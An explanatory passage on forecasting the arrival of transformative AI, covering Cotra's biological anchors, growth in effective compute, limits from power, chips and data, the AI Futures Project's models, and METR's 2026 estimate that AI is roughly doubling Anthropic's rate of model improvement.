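*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) replies that this is no defence. If an economist forecast ordinary growth but gave serious weight to the Second Coming at one extreme and to helpful aliens at the other, a prime minister would not be reassured that the two cancelled out, and would wonder how the economist had arrived at the figures in the middle. Rough guesses work for some problems. If five numbers are each wrong by a factor of two, their product will typically be wrong by a factor of four or five, since some of the errors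 offset each other. But this fails if one of the numbers has no connection to the answer.

The economist Roodman's review of an early draft, summarised in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, also mainly criticised Cotra's ecumenical approach to the anchors. Averaging reduces error when several methods noisily measure the same quantity. But the anchors' estimates differ by 13 orders of magnitude, so they are rival theories, and at most one can be about right. The weights therefore express how plausible Cotra found each theory, and another careful person could choose very different weights.

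The better defence of her approach is therefore that the formula tolerates error. The short-horizon and long-horizon anchors are five orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes 12 or 13 years to cross if compute grows 2.5-fold a year, but only five if it grows tenfold. A forecaster who expects fast growth can be very unsure about brains and still give a fairly narrow range of dates, as long as she thinks the compute required lies somewhere among the anchors.

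### The error in the growth rate

The assumption that did most to make Cotra's date late was about the growth of effective compute, not biology. Effective compute combines physical compute with the efficiency of algorithms. Astral Codex Ten reports that John Crox compared the growth rates in her model, and in a 2023 successor by Tom Davidson, with Epoch AI's data. Effective compute grew about 3.6-fold a year in the models but 10.7-fold in the data. Physical compute alone grew 3.6-fold a year, and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, compared with 1.3 times in the models.

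Cotra had taken her figure mainly from one study of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to match a program called AlexNet fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no system can yet do. Later work suggested faster progress instead, because researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for the old image task and had much more room to improve frontier models. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

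Two critics had noticed the weakness. The blogger nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's elaborate model depended on a few guesses, chiefly that computing would keep getting cheaper, and that little research supported her figure for algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, added that Cotra should have used ranges for growth rates instead of single values, which made the forecast look more certain than it was. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

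When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, the forecast date moved to 2030. Alexander takes this as a sign that the method was sound, because correcting one or two numbers brings its forecast into line with current opinion. But agreement with current opinion is weaker evidence than agreement with an event, and opinion in 2026 draws on the same growth figures. Davidson's model also includes AI speeding up research, which had made its date ten years earlier than Cotra's even before Crox's change.

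GPT-6 Astra's training compute gives a rough idea of where developers now stand among the anchors. Parekh's *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (2026) cites a New York Times count of nearly 10²⁷ operations for the model's training. If algorithms have become three times as efficient every year since 2020, they are now about 730 times as efficient, so this training was equivalent to roughly 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. The table shows when later models would reach each median, starting from September 2026.

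| Anchor | At 3.6-fold growth a year | At 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Already passed | Already passed |
| Short horizon | 2030 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2032 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 2035 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2039 | 2033 |
| Evolution | 2046 | 2037 |

At the faster rate, developers would pass anchors with a combined weight of 60% by 2031. The rate matters more than the choice between neighbouring anchors, as expected from the formula. GPT-6 Astra exceeds the lifetime anchor about 70-fold but has not transformed the world. This is evidence against that anchor, which Cotra had already given little weight.

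The factor of 730 is the least reliable number in this calculation because it assumes that efficiency improves equally for everything a transformative model would have to do. If algorithms have improved threefold a year at predicting text and solving problems whose answers can be checked, but much less at managing a long project, the correct row is further down the table.

The new methods that Yudkowsky expected have arguably begun to arrive. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* counts reasoning models as one, because letting models think for longer brought progress without the usual hundredfold increase in training compute. Alexander thinks this change is too small to explain a twenty-year error. One reader of the rebuttal agreed with him, arguing that longer thinking soon costs more than hiring a person, so developers can't keep multiplying it as they multiplied pretraining.

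### Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based his forecast in *Situational Awareness* (2024) on past AI models rather than biology. He measured the increase in effective compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4 in orders of magnitude, then asked when developers would achieve the same increase again. He compared GPT-2 with a preschool child and GPT-4 with a bright high-school student, and concluded that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible".

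The third of three components in his count, which he called "unhobbling", covers changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as training it to follow instructions, giving it tools or letting it think for longer.

| Component | GPT-2 to GPT-4, 2019 to 2023 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
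| Total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, most likely about 5 |
| Unhobbling | From text predictor to chatbot | From chatbot to a "drop-in remote worker" |

Compute and efficiency have grown at close to the pace Aschenbrenner predicted. GPT-4 is usually estimated to have taken about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so GPT-6 Astra used nearly 50 times as much, an increase of 1.7 orders of magnitude. Efficiency has tripled each year for three and a half years, which adds another 1.7. If both continue at the same pace, the total gain will be about 4.6 orders of magnitude by the end of 2027. Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, Aschenbrenner had also listed longer thinking as a likely source of progress.

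The doubtful step is the assumption that equal increases in compute produce equal gains in ability. Under the scaling formulas, each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same fraction of a model's avoidable error, but the formulas don't relate error to school years. A child's progress from preschool to high school is also a poor measure for a system that could pass a bar exam before it could reliably count the letters in a word.

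METR's time horizon gives the claim a fairer test. It rose about a hundredfold from GPT-2 to GPT-4's 3.5 minutes, and a second hundredfold increase leads to roughly six hours. Claude Opus 4.5 came close to that in November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 passed it in February 2026, almost two years ahead of Aschenbrenner's date. (The measurement for GPT-2 could be off by a factor of four or more, which makes the comparison rough.)

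On this measure, an equal gain took less additional compute than Aschenbrenner allowed. Yet neither model was a drop-in remote worker, and later, stronger models failed when Epoch AI tested them on its own staff's work. His forecast assumed that the second jump would be as large as the first and that a jump of that size from GPT-4 would reach human level. The first assumption has held up well so far, but the second was only a judgement about how far GPT-4 was from human level, which Cotra tried to estimate from brains.

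### Limits on the largest run

Both methods assume that inputs keep growing. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would permit by the end of the decade.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, central estimate | Source of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | How quickly utilities can supply enormous data centres |
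| Chips | 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP | Capacity for packaging chips and making fast memory |
| Data | 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP | The stock of text, images and video |
| Latency | 3 × 10³¹ FLOP | The time signals need to pass through a larger model and between chips |

Latency becomes a limit because each training step has to finish before the next one starts. Adding chips allows each step to process more data, but beyond some point the extra data improves the model little, and each step still takes a minimum time.

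Power is the tightest of the four constraints, and Epoch AI concluded that it would allow a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, that increase takes 6.1 years (4.5^6.1 ≈ 10,000). Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, developers would reach that scale in spring 2029.

OpenAI is behind that schedule. At 4.5-fold growth a year, its largest run would have reached about 190 times GPT-4's compute by September 2026, but GPT-6 Astra used at most 50 times as much as GPT-4. OpenAI's compute has therefore grown at most about threefold a year, and it would have to increase at least another 200-fold to reach the limit.

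| Growth from September 2026 | 10,000 times GPT-4's compute |
|---|---|
| 4.5-fold a year | Early 2030 |
| 3-fold a year | Mid-2031 |
| 2.5-fold a year | Mid-2032 |

The compute used in the largest publicly estimated training run has grown slowly recently, though other companies may have trained larger models in private. Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-6 Astra used at most twice as much 14 months later, whereas the largest run's compute had earlier grown fivefold a year.

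A training run at the limit of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need roughly the equivalent of 58 million Nvidia H100 chips, if each does about 10¹⁵ operations a second and the developer uses 40% of that capacity for 100 days. Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, which Epoch AI at one point listed as the largest known, has the equivalent of about 700,000, draws 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. At that price, 58 million would cost nearly $3 trillion, or around $1 trillion by 2030 if prices halve every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed. Doubling the length of the run and using faster, less precise arithmetic could cut the 2030 cost to about $250 billion.

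### Compute and money in late 2026

Growth in AI hardware has slowed since the rush that followed ChatGPT's release. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, find that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but Epoch AI says the signs of this are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

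| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold |
| Record for a single data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3-fold |
| Total AI computing capacity, average since 2022 | 3.3-fold |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold |
| Total AI computing capacity, latest year | 2.6-fold |
| New capacity sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold |

The spending figures come from *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026), and the 2.6-fold growth figure comes from *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (Li, 2026). Epoch AI finds that the data-centre record has doubled every seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee now holds the record.

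The leading developers' compute can grow faster than the world's supply only while their share of the supply rises. That share can still rise, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most AI chips probably serve other purposes. Suppose the developers hold a third of the world's capacity and quadruple their own each year while the total grows 2.6-fold. They would need all of it in about two and a half years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply, unless manufacturers sped up production. Epoch AI thinks this would require dramatic economic changes, with capital spending on AI already approaching $1 trillion a year.

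Developers also need some of their chips to serve customers, who use more of them as agents take on longer tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, demand for running models is growing much faster than supply. Newer chips help, since by Li's estimate the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. But a company that earns money from each answer has a reason to postpone a very large training run.

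Chip manufacturers have run into the limits that Epoch AI named in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, packaging and fast memory were in short supply in 2025, but the chips' logic circuits were not a bottleneck. Output can still jump, however. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped from one quarter of 2026 to the next.

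Money may now be a tighter constraint than power. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, the companies have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep spending at that pace, which gives investors more influence over how fast they build.

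Investors became more cautious that autumn. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reported worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and political resistance to data centres. Epoch AI's capacity figures cannot yet reflect the fall, because they describe chips sold before it. Companies also order chips and power long in advance, so a spending cut decided in late 2026 might not affect training runs until 2028.

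### Text, synthetic data and reinforcement learning

In a figure relayed by Longterm Wiki, Epoch AI puts the stock of high-quality text at about 300 trillion tokens and expects developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. The corrected Chinchilla formula shows how large a run this text could support. With 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on all of it would have 15 trillion parameters, and training would take

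6 × (1.5 × 10¹³) × (3 × 10¹⁴) = 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP

This is 27 times GPT-6 Astra's training compute, or three more years of threefold annual growth. Companies that want a model to be cheap to run make it smaller and train it on more text. At 100 tokens per parameter, the text would run out at 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, in early 2028. If training on all the text four times worked almost as well as having four times as much text, the stock would support 16 times as much compute at either ratio, and a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would reach the power limit before running out of text.

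Developers can also have models write training text. For this to teach a new model anything, the text has to be better than what the old model would usually produce. This is simple to ensure in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. A model attempts 100,000 problems, and the next model trains on the correct solutions. Reinforcement learning uses the same checks to reward the model directly. Neither method needs much human text, so training in these subjects is limited by the supply of good problems rather than the supply of text.

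Reinforcement learning takes more compute than pretraining for each thing learned. In pretraining a model gets feedback on every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right. One contributor to the discussion of *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* estimates that reinforcement learning is between a thousand and a million times less efficient than pretraining. Even at the lower figure, a shortage of text would make the limits on chips and power more pressing. In subjects where answers can't be checked automatically, such as business strategy, neither method easily replaces human text.

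### Why a slowdown makes late dates later

Aschenbrenner thought developers would use up the easy increases in spending and hardware within about a decade, so he expected AGI either by the early 2030s or much later. In 2025, Redwood Research's Greenblatt also expected compute growth to slow, starting in about four years, and therefore distrusted extrapolating trends beyond then.

A slowdown would leave the early part of a forecast almost unchanged. Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster thinks human-level AI needs up to ten more orders of magnitude of effective compute, and considers every amount in that range equally likely. Effective compute might keep growing tenfold a year, or its growth might fall to twofold a year at the start of 2031 because physical compute grows more slowly and researchers have less of it for the experiments that improve algorithms.

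| Chance of human-level AI | Growth stays tenfold | Growth falls to twofold in 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2028 | 2028 |
| 25% | 2029 | 2029 |
| 50% | 2032 | 2034 |
| 75% | 2034 | 2042 |
| 90% | 2036 | 2047 |

The slowdown delays the median by two years and the 90% date by eleven. Each year until 2031 adds ten percentage points to the chance that human-level AI has arrived, and each year after that adds only three. This could help explain the long tails in careful forecasters' curves. The tail would be shorter if AI took over enough of the research to keep algorithms improving without much extra compute.

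It also means the forecast would move much later if human-level AI did not arrive. A forecaster who reached January 2031 without it would know that the first four orders of magnitude of compute had not been enough. With six left and growth down to twofold a year, her median would move from 2034 to 2041.

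## Dates derived from AI doing AI research

If AI could do the research that improves algorithms, progress might continue at the same pace, or speed up, even after growth in computing power slowed. Better AI would speed up the research that produces still better AI. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that this feedback loop would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco centres on this idea.

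Whether the loop speeds up depends on how much each improvement in AI accelerates research and how much harder the next improvement is to find. Suppose the first doubling of AI capability takes 12 months. In the middle column of the table, each doubling makes research 50% faster, but the next doubling takes 25% more work. In the right-hand column, each doubling makes research 25% faster, and the next doubling takes 50% more work.

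| Doubling | Research gains more than the work grows | The work grows more than research gains |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10 months | 14 months |
| Fifth | 6 months | 25 months |
| Tenth | 2 months | 62 months |

The times in the middle column shrink so fast that any number of doublings would fit into six years. In practice something would stop this, because experiments need chips and take time to run. In the right-hand column, progress slows down even though AI makes researchers faster at every step. Showing that AI helps researchers is therefore not enough to show that an explosion will follow.

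### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project models this loop to forecast dates for its three milestones. An Automated Coder could replace a leading AI company's programmers, a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) could also replace the best human researchers, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would match the top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks.

In the model, AI speeds up research by writing the code for experiments and by improving "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. How fast algorithms improve depends on this work and on the compute available for experiments, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. Better algorithms and more training compute raise effective compute, which determines what the next AI can do. Since August 2026 the model has also included the time it takes to train a new AI with the improved algorithms, which makes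 very fast intelligence explosions less likely.

The model needs a figure for the effective compute at which AI becomes an Automated Coder. The group first estimated it from METR's time horizon, but nobody knows which horizon would be long enough. In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered his requirement from three years to one year, at 80% success. By August the group had two alternatives, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer the programmers' speed-up, and give a simple version of the calculation:

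months to go = d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

Here u is how many times faster programmers work today because of AI, U is the speed-up that would mark an Automated Coder, and d is how many months the extra speed, u − 1, takes to double. Kokotajlo's estimates are u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5, which put the Automated Coder 21 months away, in May 2028. Of the three, u is the hardest to estimate.

| Programmers' speed-up in August 2026 | Basis for the figure | Automated Coder |
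|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | Top of the range in a METR study | May 2029 |
| 2 times | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 times | Anthropic's staff survey in April 2026 | September 2027 |

METR thinks its figure is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that might not let them use it. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. But a more than threefold disagreement about how much AI helps now moves the date by only about 20 months.

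The doubling time comes mostly from the same Anthropic surveys, in which the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months. Taken literally, these figures mean that the extra speed doubled every two months. The group corrected for an unusually strong model at the end of that period and got about three and a half months. Exaggeration by respondents would affect this rate much only if it grew over time. Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower.

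### From *AI 2027* to August 2026

The AI Futures Project became famous for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding in early 2027, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent around the end of that year. The scenario's authors found this course of events plausible, but their median forecasts were later. The December 2025 model gave later dates, which have since moved earlier again.

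| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder | Lifland's | Halstead's |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early to mid-2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attribute the April change mainly to faster growth in the time horizon. Kokotajlo shortened his assumed doubling time from five and a half months to four. Their medians for TED-AI also moved earlier, by about a year and a half.

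Even with the new doubling time, the trend alone doesn't produce Kokotajlo's date. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about one hour in February 2026. Reaching a working year, about 2,000 hours, would take 11 more doublings, or until October 2029 at four months each. His median was more than a year earlier, so he must have expected the doubling time to shrink. The group says people disagree strongly about this assumption, which is one reason it looked for other methods.

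The August forecasts were still very uncertain. Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive before October 2070. The forecasts are also conditional on companies developing AI as fast as is technically feasible, so a pause would not prove them wrong.

### METR at Anthropic

Forecasters outside AI companies had little direct evidence of how much AI was speeding up research until METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent over eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free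 use of its models, mostly to analyse the data. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This would be a second acceleration, because growth in Epoch AI's index had already sped up by April 2024, and almost all of the earlier period falls after that.

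Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

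METR combined the scores with evidence it could not publish and judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, but researchers told METR they saw "signs of life".

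Readers can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team with the same access might have reached a different figure.

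METR also disclosed that a team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

There are two reasons to take METR's judgement seriously despite the redactions. First, it surprised METR's own staff, according to Mowshowitz, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Second, Anthropic's private estimates were close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it.

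Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, if AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's July models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

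### From a benchmark score to 1.7

The AI Futures Project needed to know how much faster AI alone was making Anthropic's progress. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the figure is 1.7, and METR's numbers lead to it in one step. A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old one, and if AI accounts for 80% of that,

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

If the causes multiply rather than add, the result is 1.9^0.8 = 1.67, or about 1.7. The 1.9 comes from benchmark scores, but the 80% is a guess, so the 1.7 is not a measurement.

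It would take much more than a 1.7-fold increase in researchers' speed to produce this. Progress comes from training compute as well as better algorithms, and researchers speed up only the algorithms. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling overall progress without extra training compute requires algorithms to improve two and a half to three times as fast. (Those figures follow if algorithms normally contribute between half and two-thirds of progress.)

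Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt for the speed at which algorithms improve:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is research labour and C is the compute for experiments. If researchers work twice as fast with the same compute, L^0.55 rises only 1.46-fold, because more of their ideas have to wait to be tested. The table assumes that algorithms normally contribute two-thirds of progress and that compute grows as before.

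| Researchers' speed | Speed of algorithmic progress | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.16 times | 1.1 times |
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 5.3 times | 2.5 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.9 times | 2.9 times |

These effects apply at the moment researchers speed up. After that, they use up the easy ideas sooner, so they have to keep getting faster just to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore suggests that Anthropic's researchers may now need to be about ten times as fast, though she calls this very uncertain. She means that each researcher would get ten days for every calendar day, which would help far more than having ten times as many researchers.

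In an informal Slack poll, Anthropic staff used emoji reactions to report how much the latest model sped up their work. The reported speedup in October was 12 times. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her estimate, but METR treated the poll as very loose evidence.

### The November forecast

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead, Kokotajlo and their colleagues all forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo, who had expected the earliest dates, had previously given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The new forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

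The group used several methods, which gave these dates for SAR:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
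| Runs of the full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about itself, so an error in either would move several dates at once. Davidson's model gives 2027 only if better software alone can keep the loop accelerating, which is the main point in dispute.

For the last row, the group took many simulated futures from the model and kept those in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. This was very unlikely under the group's August forecasts, with a probability of less than 4% even under Kokotajlo's. The runs it kept are therefore extreme, with several quantities at unusual values at once. In the typical run it kept, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. This is hard to reconcile with METR's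 finding that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important work by itself.

The predicted dates moved later when the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, because that figure implied slower growth than in most of the surviving runs. The group could not confidently explain why the original model had been wrong, and it warned that it had written the update quickly and might have made mistakes.

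Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028.

### Extra compute for experiments

Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, then changed his mind. METR had ruled out faster growth in compute for training, but not in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would multiply the overall pace by 1.24, even with no help from AI.

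He later concluded that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. Greenblatt's formula roughly explains why. If experimental compute grew in proportion to the researchers' speed, compute would account for 45% of the gain in software progress and labour for 55%. Taking 55% of the 80% that METR credited to AI gives AI a direct share of 44%. The table gives the pace that AI alone would produce with a share of 80% and with the lower share, rounded to 45%.

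| Overall pace | AI's share is 80% | AI's share is 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 times, with other developers' models included | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 times, METR's main estimate from benchmarks | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 times, the high end of METR's range | 2.6 | 1.9 |

Anthropic has not published how much compute it uses for experiments, so Tadepalli's argument rests on what a sensible company would do. METR may have seen the true figure, because it reviewed a lot of data on compute, but its reasons for the 80% are redacted.

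Whether the acceleration came from extra compute or from faster researchers matters for forecasts, because better AI can keep making researchers faster, while a company can't go on increasing its share of the world's chips for more than a few years. This holds even if the extra compute was itself an effect of AI, because Anthropic had more reason to buy it once AI had made its researchers faster. If compute produced half of the acceleration, the loop is weaker than one would infer from the 1.7.

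### How much faster researchers really work

Tadepalli also doubts the reports from Anthropic's staff. Even if AI made researchers only seven times as fast, well below the 12 in the poll, Greenblatt's formula implies that they could match their old progress with 9% of their old compute, because 7^0.55 × 0.09^0.45 is about 1. The company should therefore prefer losing 91% of its experimental compute to losing its best AI. By a similar calculation, it should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to losing that AI. He suspects that few people at Anthropic would agree.

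OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the company's best AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli reports that the company estimated the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount. He converts these answers into a speed-up of about 1.3 times, which would raise the overall pace by only 10% to 12%.

The OpenAI figure underestimates AI's whole contribution because the survey uses GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, as its baseline and so leaves out everything researchers had already gained from AI by then. OpenAI's researchers may also benefit less from AI than Anthropic's. Tadepalli expects the true speed-up to be slightly higher than 1.3. But these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between 1.3 and 12.

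People often misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a METR experiment in early 2025, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey with too few people and badly framed questions. Tadepalli adds that someone who remembers AI making one task five times faster may apply that figure to all her work. He wrote his review of METR's report in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a week without AI, but he doesn't believe he is five times as productive in general.

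An inflated answer in the Slack poll weakens Cotra's argument that a tenfold speed-up is realistic, but it does not refute METR's conclusion, which METR did not base on the poll. If researchers are really only two or three times as fast, either experimental compute grew faster than its trend, as Tadepalli thinks, or the formula underestimates how much labour matters, or progress has not doubled.

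### Google DeepMind and the strength of the loop

Google DeepMind's assessment of itself, published in October 2026, was less dramatic. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) made two findings on automated research: there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration", and AI had begun to automate some parts of the work, with humans still involved.

The company then released three more Gemini 4 models by 18 November. On 29 November the Financial Times published an interview with the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu. According to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), he said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in both the quality of the new models and the faster release schedule, but he did not claim that the process ran by itself.

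The remark and the October report need not contradict each other. AI's contribution may have grown in the weeks between them, or the more frequent releases may not mean that capabilities are improving faster. AI could also be doing a large share of the research without speeding up overall progress, if the remaining improvements have become harder to find.

A week before the interview, Tadepalli had cited Google DeepMind's recovery as evidence that AI's help was not yet decisive. He reasoned that the company probably had weaker internal models than OpenAI and Anthropic, but it had still caught up with them in public releases. Kavukcuoglu's remark weakens this argument, because AI may have helped Google DeepMind catch up.

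In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve itself but estimates that the effect would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In a simplified calculation, at a fifth of the necessary strength, an improvement worth a month of progress would speed up research enough to add another six days, then about one more day, and then almost nothing. Naam thinks companies may need better AI just to keep up their present pace, because each gain takes more resources than the last.

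He published this in September, before METR's report, and said the field needed better data and that he could be wrong. METR's evidence counts against his claim that progress shows no sign of runaway acceleration, at least at Anthropic, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But one year at double pace doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, because the AI that sped up Anthropic's research was partly the product of growing compute. A self-sustaining loop would have to continue without that growth.

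### From AI research to everything else

Even a fully automated AI laboratory would not necessarily produce human-level AI soon afterwards. In the AI Futures Model, getting from SAR to TED-AI is another AI research problem, so anything that speeds up AI research also brings TED-AI closer. Tadepalli points out that people who forecast late dates usually reject this assumption. They can accept that AI will automate AI research and still expect it to be held up in other fields, for example because developers can't collect enough data there. METR's report covers well-specified tasks at an AI company, so it gives these people no reason to change their minds.

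AI research is unusually easy for an AI to learn because the AI can run an experiment on a computer and measure the result. A drug developer may wait years to find out whether a treatment works, and faster research wouldn't make patients respond sooner.

Superintelligence could still follow SAR quickly, as Mowshowitz expects, if SAR found a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples. Such learning is possible, since human doctors become experts without seeing a million patients. Nobody knows how much research AI would need to match them, or whether better reasoning could make up for missing data. Tadepalli finds a bottleneck of this kind plausible but says he has not thought about it enough to take a firm position.

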